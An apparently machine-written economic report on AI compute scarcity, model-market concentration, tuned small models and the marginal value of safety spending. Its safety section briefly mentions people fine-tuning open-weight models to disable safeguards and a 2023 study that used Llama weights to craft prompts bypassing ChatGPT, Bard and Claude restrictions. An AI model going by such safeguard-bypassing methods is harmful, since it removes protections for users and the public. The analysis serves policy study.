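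Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimated that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic had 15–20%. The institute calls these estimates tentative, partly because nobody knows how many of the chips sold by then were already running. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world's AI compute, but perhaps half of that went to recommendation systems, advertising and cloud customers. A lab that wants those chips has to offer Google or Meta more than they earn from using them now, which is harder than outbidding a start-up.

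Epoch AI's finding and Patel's forecast can both be right, because the finding describes the stock of chips in 2025 and the forecast is about who gets the new ones. Epoch AI also expected the two labs' share to rise. In its illustration, their share of world compute starts at 20% and rises by a third each year, reaching about 47% after three years. Patel predicted that they would control most of the world's usable compute by late 2028, but his own numbers give a share similar to Epoch AI's when measured by electrical power. He expected the world to add 30, 50 and 70 gigawatts in 2026, 2027 and 2028. If the labs took 30%, 45% and 75% of those additions, they would hold about 44% of roughly 200 gigawatts. His prediction of a majority therefore depends on the labs' chips being newer and doing more work per watt.

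The surplus chips of late 2026 are a partial test of Patel's forecast that compute would become more concentrated. It will if labs take over capacity that start-ups no longer want. But Anthropic's decision not to renew its lease on 50,000 H200s shows there is a limit to what a lab will pay. At the market rate of $6.53 an hour and Colossus 1's density, a megawatt of H200s would cost about $42 million a year, most of the $50 million that Patel gave as Anthropic's highest revenue per megawatt. H200s probably earn less than that, because older chips produce fewer tokens per megawatt. Anthropic may simply have had better uses for the money.

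Patel cautioned that a lab's revenue per megawatt depends on selling a better model than its competitors. In August, he said, OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding back their best models. OpenAI hadn't released Astra, and Anthropic hadn't released what people widely believed to be the next version of Mythos, its most capable line. If competitors catch up with the models on sale, revenue per megawatt stalls and the labs can't bid as much for chips. Patel thought they would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to win 70% of new compute in 2028, so a long delay in releasing models could prevent them from winning that share.

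### Limits instead of higher prices

AI companies that run out of capacity often limit use rather than raise prices until demand falls. One reason is that flat monthly subscriptions bring in no extra money from heavy users. Customers who pay by the token cover the cost of what they use, so usage limits fall mostly on subscribers, as an expert explains in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

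In spring 2026, Anthropic counted work done between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time more heavily against subscribers' allowances, according to Alderson's *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (2026). This works like a higher price at peak hours and moves some jobs to times when chips are idle. But it can't add capacity, and demand for Anthropic's services was growing too fast for rescheduling to be enough. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that paying customers were facing outages as well as limits.

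Providers can also save compute by giving people a smaller model. ChatGPT's Auto mode sends easy questions to a model that answers immediately and hard ones to a model that reasons for longer. Anthropic began making Sonnet the default instead of its most powerful model. These sellers responded to scarce compute by moving customers to cheaper models, whereas Dwarkesh Patel had argued that expensive compute pushes buyers towards the best ones.

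When compute is scarce, enterprise customers have an advantage in getting it because their agents earn more for the provider than free or subsidised chat does. In Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that ChatGPT's huge consumer base has become a burden for OpenAI, because chips that serve free users can't serve businesses and advertising doesn't yet bring in enough money to make up for it. Meta has no cloud business to protect and already sells advertising, so he expects it to find the consumer market easier to serve. If he is right, scarce compute could result in different companies leading the consumer and business markets.

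### Their own products and research come first

Cloud companies also compete with their customers for chips. Microsoft missed investors' growth expectations for its Azure cloud in one quarter because it had kept capacity for itself. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said Microsoft supplies its Copilot products first, then its own research, and gives Azure customers what remains. She said Azure's growth would have exceeded 40% if it had received all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters. Microsoft chooses which models Copilot uses, while Azure customers can often choose for themselves, so putting Copilot first probably favours a few models.

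Inside the labs, research is the main other use for chips that could serve customers. Dylan Patel said labs usually use 50% of their compute for research, 10% for developing models for release, and 40% for inference. He expected inference's share to fall, even as each megawatt used for it earned more. Dwarkesh Patel asked how shareholders would react to a lab giving up sales for research. In his example, a lab with 20 gigawatts that could earn $100 billion a year from each would lose $200 billion in annual sales by moving another 10% of its compute to research. Dylan Patel replied that executives and boards would accept the loss because they expect more advanced AI to be worth far more.

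He believed this shift had already begun, since Anthropic kept adding compute while its revenue stopped accelerating. This is weak evidence, because price cuts or weaker demand could also slow revenue growth even if no chips moved to research.

Customers can get more compute even when a lab gives them a smaller share of it. If a lab doubles its fleet from 5 to 10 gigawatts and cuts the share for customer inference from 40% to 30%, its customers get 3 gigawatts instead of 2. They would have had 4 at the old share, so the lab may still have to turn people away. Its most capable models may also do more of their work inside the company over time, where safety work has to take a different form.

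### Too few chips or too much risk

A lab may keep a model from most customers because it is short of compute or worried about misuse. In spring 2026 Anthropic limited its new model, Mythos, to about forty organisations, according to Tunguz. The company said the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled humans, and that it wanted defenders to use it first.

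Thompson took the danger seriously but pointed out that the restriction suited Anthropic commercially. The company was already struggling to serve its existing models, and a wider release, especially to people on flat subscriptions, would have worsened the shortage. The restriction also made Mythos harder to copy. Anthropic had accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Thompson argued that copying also hurts a lab in the chip market, because good open models make compute more valuable to everyone bidding against the lab.

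A lab that restricts access to a model because it lacks capacity should admit the customers who pay most for each unit of compute, and open the model to others as new chips arrive. If it restricts access to prevent misuse, it should choose customers by who they are and what they plan to do, and keep the restriction even when it has spare chips.

The early Mythos customers fit both descriptions, since they had important software to protect and could afford high prices. Later evidence points more towards safety. By August, Anthropic had added compute from Colossus 1, yet Patel complained that the company had "neutered" Mythos and that customers couldn't use it for tasks such as making inference more efficient. Blocking one kind of task saves little compute, so a shortage is a poor explanation, though a wish to protect Anthropic's technical lead could be part of the reason. The reason matters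 for forecasts because new data centres would end a restriction caused by scarce compute but might leave one imposed for safety in place for years.

### Where the excluded customers go

Some of the people affected by a limit will use another model, whatever the reason for the limit. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reports that Anthropic's frequent outages pushed some enterprise clients to competitors. Tunguz called this "forced diversification" and expected developers to turn to smaller models and on-premises hardware.

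Rationing can spread use across more models even when most people want the same one. Suppose 70 of 100 equal jobs would go to model A and 30 to model B, but A has room for only 50. Ten of the excluded jobs go to B and two go to each of five small models. The concentration index falls from 5,800 to 4,120, although no one's preferences have changed. Raising A's price could have a similar effect, but it would drive out the jobs worth least to customers, whereas an outage stops valuable and trivial jobs alike.

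The excluded customers can switch only if another supplier has chips to serve them. If labs outbid the companies that host open models for the same data centres, open models become scarce too, and some jobs won't get done. Open models gained share during the shortage of 2026, so their hosts evidently found enough capacity to grow. The models' low prices probably explain much of that gain, though the usage data can't separate people who left closed models to save money from people who ran into a limit.

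Scarcity can therefore concentrate chips in a few labs while AI use spreads across more suppliers. A lab could hold half of the world's compute, use most of it for research, and serve a shrinking share of everyone else's AI work.

### Economies of scale

AI development favoured large companies before the recent shortage. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides a model's costs into a large fixed cost for the initial training, a smaller fixed cost for adapting the model to each use, and a low cost for each answer. If a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 per million tokens to run, a developer that sells 100 trillion tokens has an average cost of $11 per million tokens, including $10 for training. A developer that sells ten times as many has an average cost of $2. Developers can also spread the training cost over many industries, such as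 law, medicine and programming, because the same model can serve them all.

Korinek and Vipra expected this to produce a two-tier market. Only a few well-funded labs could afford to train the best models, and those labs would have some power to set prices. Less advanced models need less compute, so many companies could compete to supply them, and developers who release their weights for free would push prices down further.

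The leading labs' position was weaker than Korinek and Vipra had expected. In their November 2024 revision, *Concentrating Intelligence*, they reported that 16 labs had models better than the original GPT-4, which had been far ahead of its competitors a year earlier. People who compared answers from the two top-ranked models preferred the leader's only about 55% of the time. Korinek and Vipra described the market as close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of nearly identical products undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of one more unit. They still thought economies of scale might later concentrate the market.

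### What scarcity adds

Expensive compute raises the fixed cost of reaching the frontier. Patel estimated that the initial training of Mythos used a little under 200 megawatts for about two months. That much compute would cost about $330 million to $500 million at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt per year, or about $830 million to $1.3 billion at the rents SpaceX charged. Experiments use far more compute than the final training run, so the full increase for a new entrant would be much larger.

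A shortage also weakens price competition. A seller gains nothing by undercutting a rival if it has no spare chips to serve the customers it attracts. The near-Bertrand pricing of 2024 depended on labs having enough capacity to serve one another's customers. Anthropic's margin on inference rose sharply while it couldn't meet all its demand.

Rivals may even find it more profitable to rent out their chips than to compete. Korinek and Vipra cited xAI as evidence of how open the frontier was, because its model had entered the top three within 17 months of the company's founding. By late 2026 xAI belonged to SpaceX, which earned more than half its money from renting compute to Anthropic and Google while Musk sidelined some internal AI projects (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*). In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Meta was also in talks to lease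 capacity to Anthropic, in a deal worth up to $10 billion over two years. Economies of scale alone wouldn't produce deals like these, because Anthropic could rent chips elsewhere if they were plentiful. Both xAI and Meta were still competing, though. xAI was expanding a second site, Colossus 2, and Meta had released a new model.

The timing fits the idea that scarcity protects leaders, at least up to 2025. Chip rents fell from late 2023 to mid-2025, and over much of that period many labs caught up with GPT-4. Knowledge of how to train such models was also spreading, so falling rents aren't the only explanation. The leaders' success can also cause scarcity. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause of the 30% rise in chip rents in early 2026, so their success probably helped create the shortage that then made it harder for others to compete.

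Chinese developers are the best evidence that a chip shortage doesn't keep everyone else away from the frontier. Patel estimates that most of the leading Chinese labs have 100 to 200 megawatts in total, whereas he expected Anthropic to have more than 5,000 by the end of 2026. Moonshot still released K3, which performs close to the frontier, during the shortage. Scarcity seems to have affected who holds the chips and earns the profits more than who can build a strong model.

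## The argument that cheap compute spreads use over many small tuned models

If compute were cheap, a business might stop sharing a few general models with everyone else. It could download a small open-weight model, fine-tune it on its own records, and run it for a fraction of what a frontier model costs. The claim that many businesses would do this rests on four premises:

1. Cheap compute makes fine-tuning cheap.
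2. Much of the work that businesses give to AI needs only modest ability.
3. A small tuned model does that work as well as a frontier model.
4. Businesses will tune and run such models because it saves them money.

There is good evidence that much of the work is easy, but much less that businesses will tune a small model when they could buy a cheap general one.

### Nvidia's case for small models

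The most detailed case comes from *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper by Belcak and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia. They count a model as small if it runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user, which in 2025 meant most models under 10 billion parameters. They argue that agents split a big job into narrow steps, such as interpreting a command, calling a software tool or filling in a template, and that a general model's wider abilities are wasted on these steps. Tuning can also teach a small model to answer only in the format that the agent's software accepts, so the software fails less often.

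According to the paper, serving a 7-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as serving one with 70 to 175 billion. The paper also describes how to switch. A company records the requests its agent sends to a large model and removes personal data. Software then groups the requests into recurring tasks, and engineers tune a small model for each task on 10,000 to 100,000 recorded examples. The tuning takes a few GPU-hours.

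Belcak and colleagues estimate that small models could reliably handle about 40%, 60% and 70% of the model requests in three open-source agents. These percentages are informed guesses based on the kinds of request each agent makes, because the researchers didn't replace the models and measure what happened.

Nvidia has a commercial interest in the argument, although the paper says the views are the authors' own. The company is expanding its own family of open models, hoping that customisable AI will increase demand for its chips, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). It also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main library of open models, for $12.9 billion. Small models need fewer chips per answer, which by itself would hurt Nvidia. But if thousands of companies ran their own models, Nvidia would depend less on a few giant customers, some of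 which design their own chips.

### Who tuned and who only switched

Some large companies have done roughly what Nvidia's researchers recommend. Pinterest further trains open models on its own data. Gergely reports in *The Pulse* that Pinterest's chief executive told investors these models outperform closed ones on the company's tasks at less than 8% of the cost per transaction. That figure probably leaves out the salaries of the people who train the models. AT&T customises open-weight models to transcribe calls and help with customer service. Tan (2026) reports in *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI* that open models rose from 20% of AT&T's AI use in May to 40% by September, and that the company says it saves up to 80% on AI costs.

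More of the 2026 reports describe companies that bought a cheaper general model. Lindy, a start-up of over two dozen people that sells AI assistants, was spending more on Anthropic's models than on its payroll. In June it moved all its traffic to DeepSeek-V4, which its founder called ten times cheaper, according to NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026).

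Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months, according to *Companies are shifting toward cheaper open‑source AI models to rein in costs* (Nolan, 2026). The company then moved some tasks to open models run by outside hosts and began testing available models every week on real work. In Uber's tests, a code review cost at most 30 cents on an open model and between 50 cents and $2.50 on a frontier model. Gergely reports that Uber's cost per AI session fell by 52%. Total spending has nevertheless been flat since March because staff used AI more.

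These companies switched because their bills were too high, whereas the argument from cheap compute implies that they would switch when AI became affordable. In spring 2026, technology executives were praising "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as 'tokenmaxxing' fades as a corporate fad* that by July employers had seen costs rise without a similar rise in productivity. Token prices fell throughout, but agents used so many more tokens that bills still grew.

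Tuned models may be used much more than the public rankings show. According to SemiAnalysis, the host Fireworks alone processes over 40 trillion tokens a day. That is over 280 trillion a week, more than OpenRouter was handling in late November. Tuned models surely account for some of this, but the total doesn't separate them from ordinary open models.

### Whether a small tuned model is good enough

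Small models have beaten much larger ones on narrow tests. Belcak and colleagues cite an 8-billion-parameter model from Salesforce that outscored GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling software tools. Those larger models were general models from 2024, though. The researchers concede that large models usually beat small ones of the same generation at general language understanding, but they argue that tuning closes the gap on a single task and that agents break hard problems into steps simple enough for a small model.

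Errors accumulate when a model breaks a problem into steps. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and one failed step ruins the job. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the agent finishes 82% of its jobs, compared with 67% if each step succeeds 98% of the time. A small model that looks almost as good as a larger one on each step can therefore be clearly worse at the whole job.

How much this matters depends on how serious a mistake would be. The founder of Comment.io, a start-up that makes document software for programmers and agents, told NPR that a cheaper model isn't worth it if his team then spends two or three weeks fixing its errors. A slightly weaker model is probably fine for transcribing calls, where a wrong word rarely does much damage.

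### When tuning pays for itself

A company that tunes a model pays a fixed cost once and then saves money on every token:

break-even volume = fixed cost of tuning ÷ saving per million tokens

Compute is a tiny part of the fixed cost of tuning a small model. Tinker, a tuning service from the start-up Thinking Machines, charges $0.44 per million training tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model (Huynh, 2026, *Tinker Model Pricing*). If a company trains three times on 50,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, it pays for 150 million tokens, or $66. Someone also has to collect the examples, write tests and connect the model to the company's software. If that takes three months of an engineer's time at $20,000 a month, the project costs about $60,000.

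Cheap compute makes tuning cheaper, but the saving hardly affects the decision to tune a model. If Tinker doubled its prices, this project would cost another $66. Compute prices matter much more to a company like Cursor, which retrained a trillion-parameter model.

The saving per million tokens depends on what the company would otherwise use. Suppose the tuned model costs 20 cents per million tokens to run. 商傳媒's *AI運算成本暴增* (2026) reports that the bank Citi put the average price of top models at $4 in June 2026. The table also includes the 68 cents that Ramp's customers paid on average in September and the 50 cents that Tunguz calculated for six popular cheap models in August.

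| Price of the alternative, per million tokens | Saving per million | Break-even volume | Monthly volume if the tuned model lasts 12 months | Monthly volume if it lasts 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 (top models) | $3.80 | 16 billion tokens | 1.3 billion | 2.6 billion |
| $0.68 (Ramp average) | $0.48 | 125 billion tokens | 10 billion | 21 billion |
| $0.50 (cheap general models) | $0.30 | 200 billion tokens | 17 billion | 33 billion |

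Compared with using a top model, the company breaks even at 1.3 billion tokens a month, or about 500 agent requests a day at the average size on OpenRouter. It needs nearly 13 times as many tokens to break even against a cheap general model. This is a serious problem for the argument, because whatever makes small tuned models cheap to run also lowers the price of general ones, and tuning saves less as that price falls.

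Most firms don't use enough AI to recover the cost of tuning a model. The median firm among Ramp's customers spent $16.32 per employee in October. At that rate, a firm with 100 employees would spend less than $20,000 a year, so it couldn't recover the $60,000 cost of tuning within a year even if the tuned model cost nothing to run. A firm of the same size that spent as much per employee as the typical firm in the top 1% would spend about $12 million a year, so tuning would be an easy decision.

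The 20-cent running cost also assumes that the model shares its chips with other customers' work. If the company rents an H100 at $3.08 an hour, it pays about $2,250 a month, including nights and weekends when nobody sends requests. With a 12-month life and the $4 alternative, the break-even volume then rises from 1.3 to 1.8 billion tokens a month. Belcak and colleagues acknowledge that specialised models are harder to keep busy and that companies often forget to count the staff who maintain them. They say "the jury is still out" on whether these costs cancel the savings.

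Switching to any new model also has costs. Frank Nagle, a researcher quoted by MIT Sloan, notes that an estimate of $25 billion in annual savings from open models leaves these out. Companies build tools and habits around the model they already have, so switching may save money eventually but cost more at first.

### How long a tuned model stays useful

A company has no reason to keep a tuned model once a new general model does the job better for the same price, so the tuned model's useful life ends there. Halving that life doubles the monthly volume needed to break even.

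General models lose market share quickly. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked weekly sales on OpenRouter and found that the median frontier model lost half its revenue share within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. Newer models from other companies took about four-fifths of the lost share. The market grew so fast that the median model still on sale a year later earned about as much in dollars as before, so some of the decline in share came from new spending on other models. But share also fell within individual applications, which suggests that many customers do switch models.

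A frontier model's share halved in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but it did not decline in translation. A company might use a model tuned for translation for years, while one tuned for programming could be outdated before the company finishes testing it.

A company that has to replace its tuned model may be able to reuse some of its earlier work. If $40,000 of the original $60,000 went on reusable examples and tests, the second version costs $20,000. Two six-month models then cost $80,000 a year instead of $120,000, and the break-even volume against a top model falls from about 2.6 billion tokens a month to about 1.8 billion.

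When the base model is closed, its developer decides how long customers can use a tuned version. OpenAI closed its self-service tuning platform to new organisations in May 2026. In July it stopped new tuning jobs for existing organisations that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. Customers can use their existing tuned models only until OpenAI retires the base models. Low demand could explain the decision, but OpenAI may also have had more profitable uses for the chips. Either way, a company that wants to keep a tuned model for years is safer with open weights.

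Even a business that saves money by tuning small models may not keep using them. It can spend the savings on better models, as OpenRouter's customers did while prices fell in 2025.

### Routing

A company can use several models, with routing software that sends easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. The software can classify each request in advance, or it can send every request to the cheap model first and pass on those that model can't handle. The law start-up Harvey uses the second method, according to 锦缎's *硅谷开始在大模型上“消费降级”了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Harvey uses GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, for routine work, and GLM-5.2 can call Anthropic's Fable 5 for tasks it classifies as too hard.

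If every request starts with the cheap model, the average cost is:

cost per job = cost on the cheap model + share passed on × cost on the expensive model

Suppose 100 jobs each use a million tokens, and a million tokens cost 50 cents on a cheap model and $20 on Fable 5. Running every job on Fable 5 alone would cost $2,000. If the cheap model tries every job first and 30 then go to Fable 5, the total is $50 + $600 = $650, about a third as much. Digital Today reports that Harvey also cut its costs to a third, without lowering quality, by mixing an earlier GLM model with Claude Opus. AT&T's costs for some advanced tasks fell by up to 56% after it began using a router, while quality fell by 2%.

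The savings depend on the cheap model passing on the jobs it can't do. If it keeps five of them, and each mistake costs more than $270 to fix, the company loses the whole $1,350 it saved.

Routing spreads work over more models, but spending can stay concentrated. In the example, the cheap model processes 77% of the tokens but receives 8% of the spending. This split is more extreme than the one between open and closed models on OpenRouter.

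The cheap model in a routing system needn't be small. Cursor's Composer 2, for example, is a large tuned model. Cursor had AI build a web browser from scratch, which cost just over $10,000 with GPT-5.5 alone and $1,339 with Composer and Claude Opus 4.8 together. Cursor sells Composer, so it had a reason to publicise the result.

### Expensive compute can favour small models too

Because a small model needs less compute per answer, higher rents can widen its price advantage in dollars and push some buyers towards it, as in the earlier examples. Expensive compute may also lead developers to build smaller models. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, model a single company that chooses how large a model to train. A larger model is good enough for more customers and can sell at a higher price, but it costs more to train and to run. The company's profit is

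profit = p·t − (6nd + 2nt) ÷ E

where p is the price per token, t the number of tokens sold, n the number of parameters, d the number of training tokens, and E the amount of computation a dollar buys. The most profitable n rises roughly in proportion to E. When the B200's rent rose by 57% in the year to late November, a dollar bought about 36% less computation on that chip. In the middle version of the theory, the best model size would also fall by about 36%.

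The theory is only a rough guide, because it leaves out competition between developers and describes long-run trends. When a developer is short of training data rather than compute, the best model size doesn't depend on E. Developers in 2026 didn't obviously build smaller models. For example, Moonshot released K3 during the shortage, and it has more than twice as many parameters as K2.5.

Either rising or falling compute prices can therefore increase the use of small models, so this growth by itself is weak evidence of which change caused it.

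### Falling costs help leaders and followers

Cheaper compute also affects who can train a capable model in the first place. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start from the performance that a given budget can buy:

performance = f_a(f_h(budget))

The function f_h converts dollars into computation and improves as chips deliver more computation per dollar. The function f_a converts computation into performance and improves as researchers find better training methods. Improving either function has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more companies can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so the biggest spenders reach abilities nobody had before.

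Suppose a large lab, a mid-sized company and a hobbyist keep their budgets constant. The lab is the first to train a model that can write working software. Later, the mid-sized company can afford to do the same, and eventually so can the hobbyist. By then the lab is training models for harder tasks.

By the paper's figures, chips for AI doubled in value for money about every two years, and better methods halved the compute needed for an image-recognition task every nine months. Together these make a training budget about 3.6 times as effective each year. At that rate, a company that spends a hundredth as much as the leader reaches the same performance about three and a half years later. Even if rents rose 57% and chips stopped improving, a dollar would still go about 60% further after a year if methods kept improving at the same pace.

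Leading developers keep their advantage only while better performance is worth paying for. Once a model recognises every command a voice-controlled appliance accepts, a more accurate model adds nothing, and smaller developers catch up. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Translation may be close to its ceiling, which would explain why older translation models kept their customers. Where there is no ceiling, smaller companies may have to specialise, as some did in 2023 with financial models that were worse than GPT-4 in general but better at finance. Cheap compute could therefore produce many specialised models and still leave the hardest work with a few labs.

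### How far behind the widely available models are

The actual delay is much shorter than three and a half years because most companies can download a model from a well-funded developer instead of training their own. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models since January had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. On its index of general ability, that difference was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag had grown slightly since October 2025, when Epoch AI put it at about three months.

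The lag is longer on some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test in September 2026, and of six to seven months in cybersecurity in October. In August, the UK government's AI institute estimated a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Any such estimate depends on the tests used, because a test that most models have mastered can't show how far ahead the leader is.

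The latest estimate for models that run on a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 is from August 2025, when Epoch AI found that they matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that developers often optimise small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer.

These lags support the view that modest hardware will soon be enough for much of today's work, but they weaken the case for tuning. If a company tunes a small model only to match the current frontier on one task, an untuned model of similar size may do the task as well within about a year. The 12-month life in the break-even table is therefore fairly optimistic. Tuning is likely to stay worthwhile for longer when it teaches a model something that general training can't, such as what Pinterest knows about its users.

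## What makes a unit of safety spending worth more in one place than another

A safety team with $1 million could test one popular model thoroughly, or it could check some of the many models that other companies have derived from it. To compare the two, it needs the marginal value of each, which is the harm that the next dollar would prevent:

harm prevented per dollar = total harm × share reached × fraction prevented × carry-over ÷ cost

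The share reached is the share of all AI harm that passes through the point where the team intervenes, including harm from models further down the chain. The fraction prevented is the fraction of that harm the measure would stop at full strength. Carry-over is how much of the effect remains after other companies have modified the models into the versions people use. It is 100% if the team tests those versions directly.

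### The same test in three places

Suppose harm is proportional to use, and a $1 million test and the fixes that follow remove 20% of the harm a model causes. In one market, five models split 90% of use equally. In another, use is spread equally across 10,000 models derived from ten base models, 1,000 from each, and half the benefit of testing a base model passes to its derivatives.

| What the $1 million tests | Share reached | Fraction prevented | Carry-over | Total harm removed |
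|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of five leading models | 18% | 20% | 100% | 3.6% |
| One of 10,000 derived models | 0.01% | 20% | 100% | 0.002% |
| One of ten base models | 10% | 20% | 50% | 1% |

Testing all five leading models costs $5 million and removes 18% of the harm. In the dispersed market, testing all ten base models costs $10 million and removes 10%, while testing every derived model costs $10 billion and removes 20%. Testing a base model removes 500 times as much harm as testing one of its derivatives, so testing derivatives is a better use of money only if each test costs less than $2,000. An automated test might cost that little.

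The 50% carry-over is an assumption, and a lot depends on how well safeguards survive further training. But a base model with thousands of derivatives can be worth testing even if little of the benefit carries over. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells one model to several competing firms, all of which can pay for extra safety training. A firm's effective amount of safety data is

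own examples + (provider's examples)^ρ

where ρ is between 0 and 1, because the provider's examples fit the firm's task less well than its own. If ρ is 0.5, then 10,000 examples from the provider are worth only 100 of the firm's own. If 1,000 firms use the model, though, the provider's work replaces 100,000 examples that they would otherwise have had to collect.

### Why the next dollar differs from the last one

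A second test of the same model usually finds less than the first. If each $1 million test removes 20% of a model's remaining harm, the second test of a leading model removes 2.9% of total harm and the seventh only 0.9%. A first test of a model with 5% of use removes 1%, slightly more than that seventh test. A popular model that many people have already tested can therefore be a worse target than a less popular one that nobody has tested.

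Other companies may also change their spending in response. In Tsoy's model, each firm aims for a certain level of safety and buys less safety training when the provider does more. Suppose a firm wants the equivalent of 100 safety training examples. If the provider's contribution is equivalent to 40, the firm collects 60 itself. If the provider's contribution rises to 70, the firm collects 30, and its product is no safer. Users benefit only once the provider's contribution exceeds 100. A funder who pays for tests of a base model may therefore save money for the companies that use it without preventing any harm.

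A similar response might occur in the other direction. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a model in which a weak safety standard that applies only to the companies adapting an AI model can make the final product less safe, probably because the original developer leaves more of the work to them. Tsoy uses different assumptions about costs and competition and doesn't find this effect. Both models suggest estimating the fraction prevented as the net change after everyone has adjusted.

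The team also has to decide which measure of usage best tracks harm. Tsoy assumes that accidents rise in proportion to tokens. By that standard, the best target for safety spending on OpenRouter in late November 2026 was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with about 43% of tokens. But most of an agent's tokens are text that it rereads at every step, and rereading can't cause accidents such as deleting a file. The number of actions an agent takes would be a better guide to agent accidents, and the number of users would be a better guide to harm from bad medical advice. Expensive models may also do the jobs where mistakes are most harmful, in which case each model's share of spending would matter too.

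### Harm that doesn't follow use

The calculations so far apply to usage-driven harm, which grows with how much people use a model. Access-driven harm depends on whether someone who wants to do damage can get any capable, poorly safeguarded model, however few other people use it. Market share is a bad guide to this kind of harm. Suppose a cyberattack takes 50 million tokens, as much as the busy programmer's agent in an earlier example used in a day. That is 0.00002% of a week's traffic on OpenRouter. A model used only for this attack would rank last by use, which would make testing it seem pointless.

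Access-driven harm depends on whether the model is capable enough for the job and whether anything stops it from helping. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that people have fine-tuned many open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or to disable safeguards. Many of these models are probably too weak to help with a serious attack. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to obtain. It recommends the most intensive pre-release testing for open models that would be more capable than the best closed ones. It also finds that most evaluations don't systematically compare a model with what people could already use.

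That comparison can mislead when releases come in quick succession. If each of five releases makes an attack 10% more likely than the one before, each increase looks small, but together they raise the risk by 61%.

An open model can also weaken the safeguards on other models. Korinek and Vipra cite a 2023 case in which researchers used the published weights of Meta's Llama to construct prompts that got around the safety restrictions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. Llama could make those models less safe even if it was less capable or less popular than they were.

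Some harms depend both on whether someone can get a model that will help and on how much they use it. A fraudster needs a model that will write scam messages, and the losses grow with the number of messages. Safeguards on popular models can reduce such harm even when a few unguarded models exist, especially if those are expensive or awkward to run at scale.

### How long a refusal is worth something

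Suppose only one model can help with a certain attack, and its refusals stop 90% of attempts. Then an equally capable model without refusals becomes available, and 95% of the people who would have been refused use it instead. The first model's refusals now prevent only 4.5% of attempts (90% × 5%), those by people who don't know about the alternative or can't run it. Making the refusals perfect would raise this to 5%.

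In its 2025 safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards would reduce risk less if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would still keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This may help prevent developers from weakening their safeguards to match each other's. But when harm depends on a user getting help from a model, stricter refusals do little good if the user can get the same help elsewhere.

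Refusals delay attackers until a substitute model arrives. If refusals stop nine attacks a month and an equally capable open model appears after five months, they stop 45 attacks. Some of those attackers will try again later, so the delay is worth most if defenders use it. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call this interval the "critical period". They recommend that leading developers warn governments about new dangerous abilities and use their stronger models for defence, for example to find software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them.

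This works less well where attack is inherently easier than defence, which Heim and Pilz think may be true of biotechnology. There it may be more useful to lengthen the delay, and one way they suggest is to limit irresponsible actors' access to compute. High chip rents alone are unlikely to do this. An attacker who rents sixteen B200s for a day to run a large downloaded model pays about $2,770 at the late-November 2026 price, roughly $1,000 more than a year earlier, and that wouldn't deter anyone planning a serious attack.

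### Three ways in which efforts combine

The value of one company's safety work also depends on what other companies do. Safety is partly a public good, meaning that people can benefit from it without using it up and can't easily be excluded from it. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes three ways in which separate efforts produce a public good. The amount produced depends on the total of all contributions under the sum rule, only the smallest contribution under the weakest-link rule, and only the largest under the best-shot rule.

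The economist Hal Varian applied these rules to computer security in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. In his model, each party weighs the cost of its own effort against what it would lose if the system failed. Suppose two AI companies share a risk. A failure would cost company A $9 million, company B $4 million and the rest of society $36 million. The chance of failure is 1/(1 + x), where x is the spending that counts under each rule, in millions of dollars. Each company stops spending when another dollar would reduce its expected loss by less than a dollar. On its own, A would spend $2 million and B would spend $1 million.

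| Rule | What the companies do | Chance of failure | What would be best for society | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | A spends $2m, B nothing | 33% | $6m in total | 14% |
| Weakest link | $1m each | 50% | About $4m each | 20% |
| Best shot | A spends $2m, or B spends $1m | 33% or 50% | $6m by one company | 14% |

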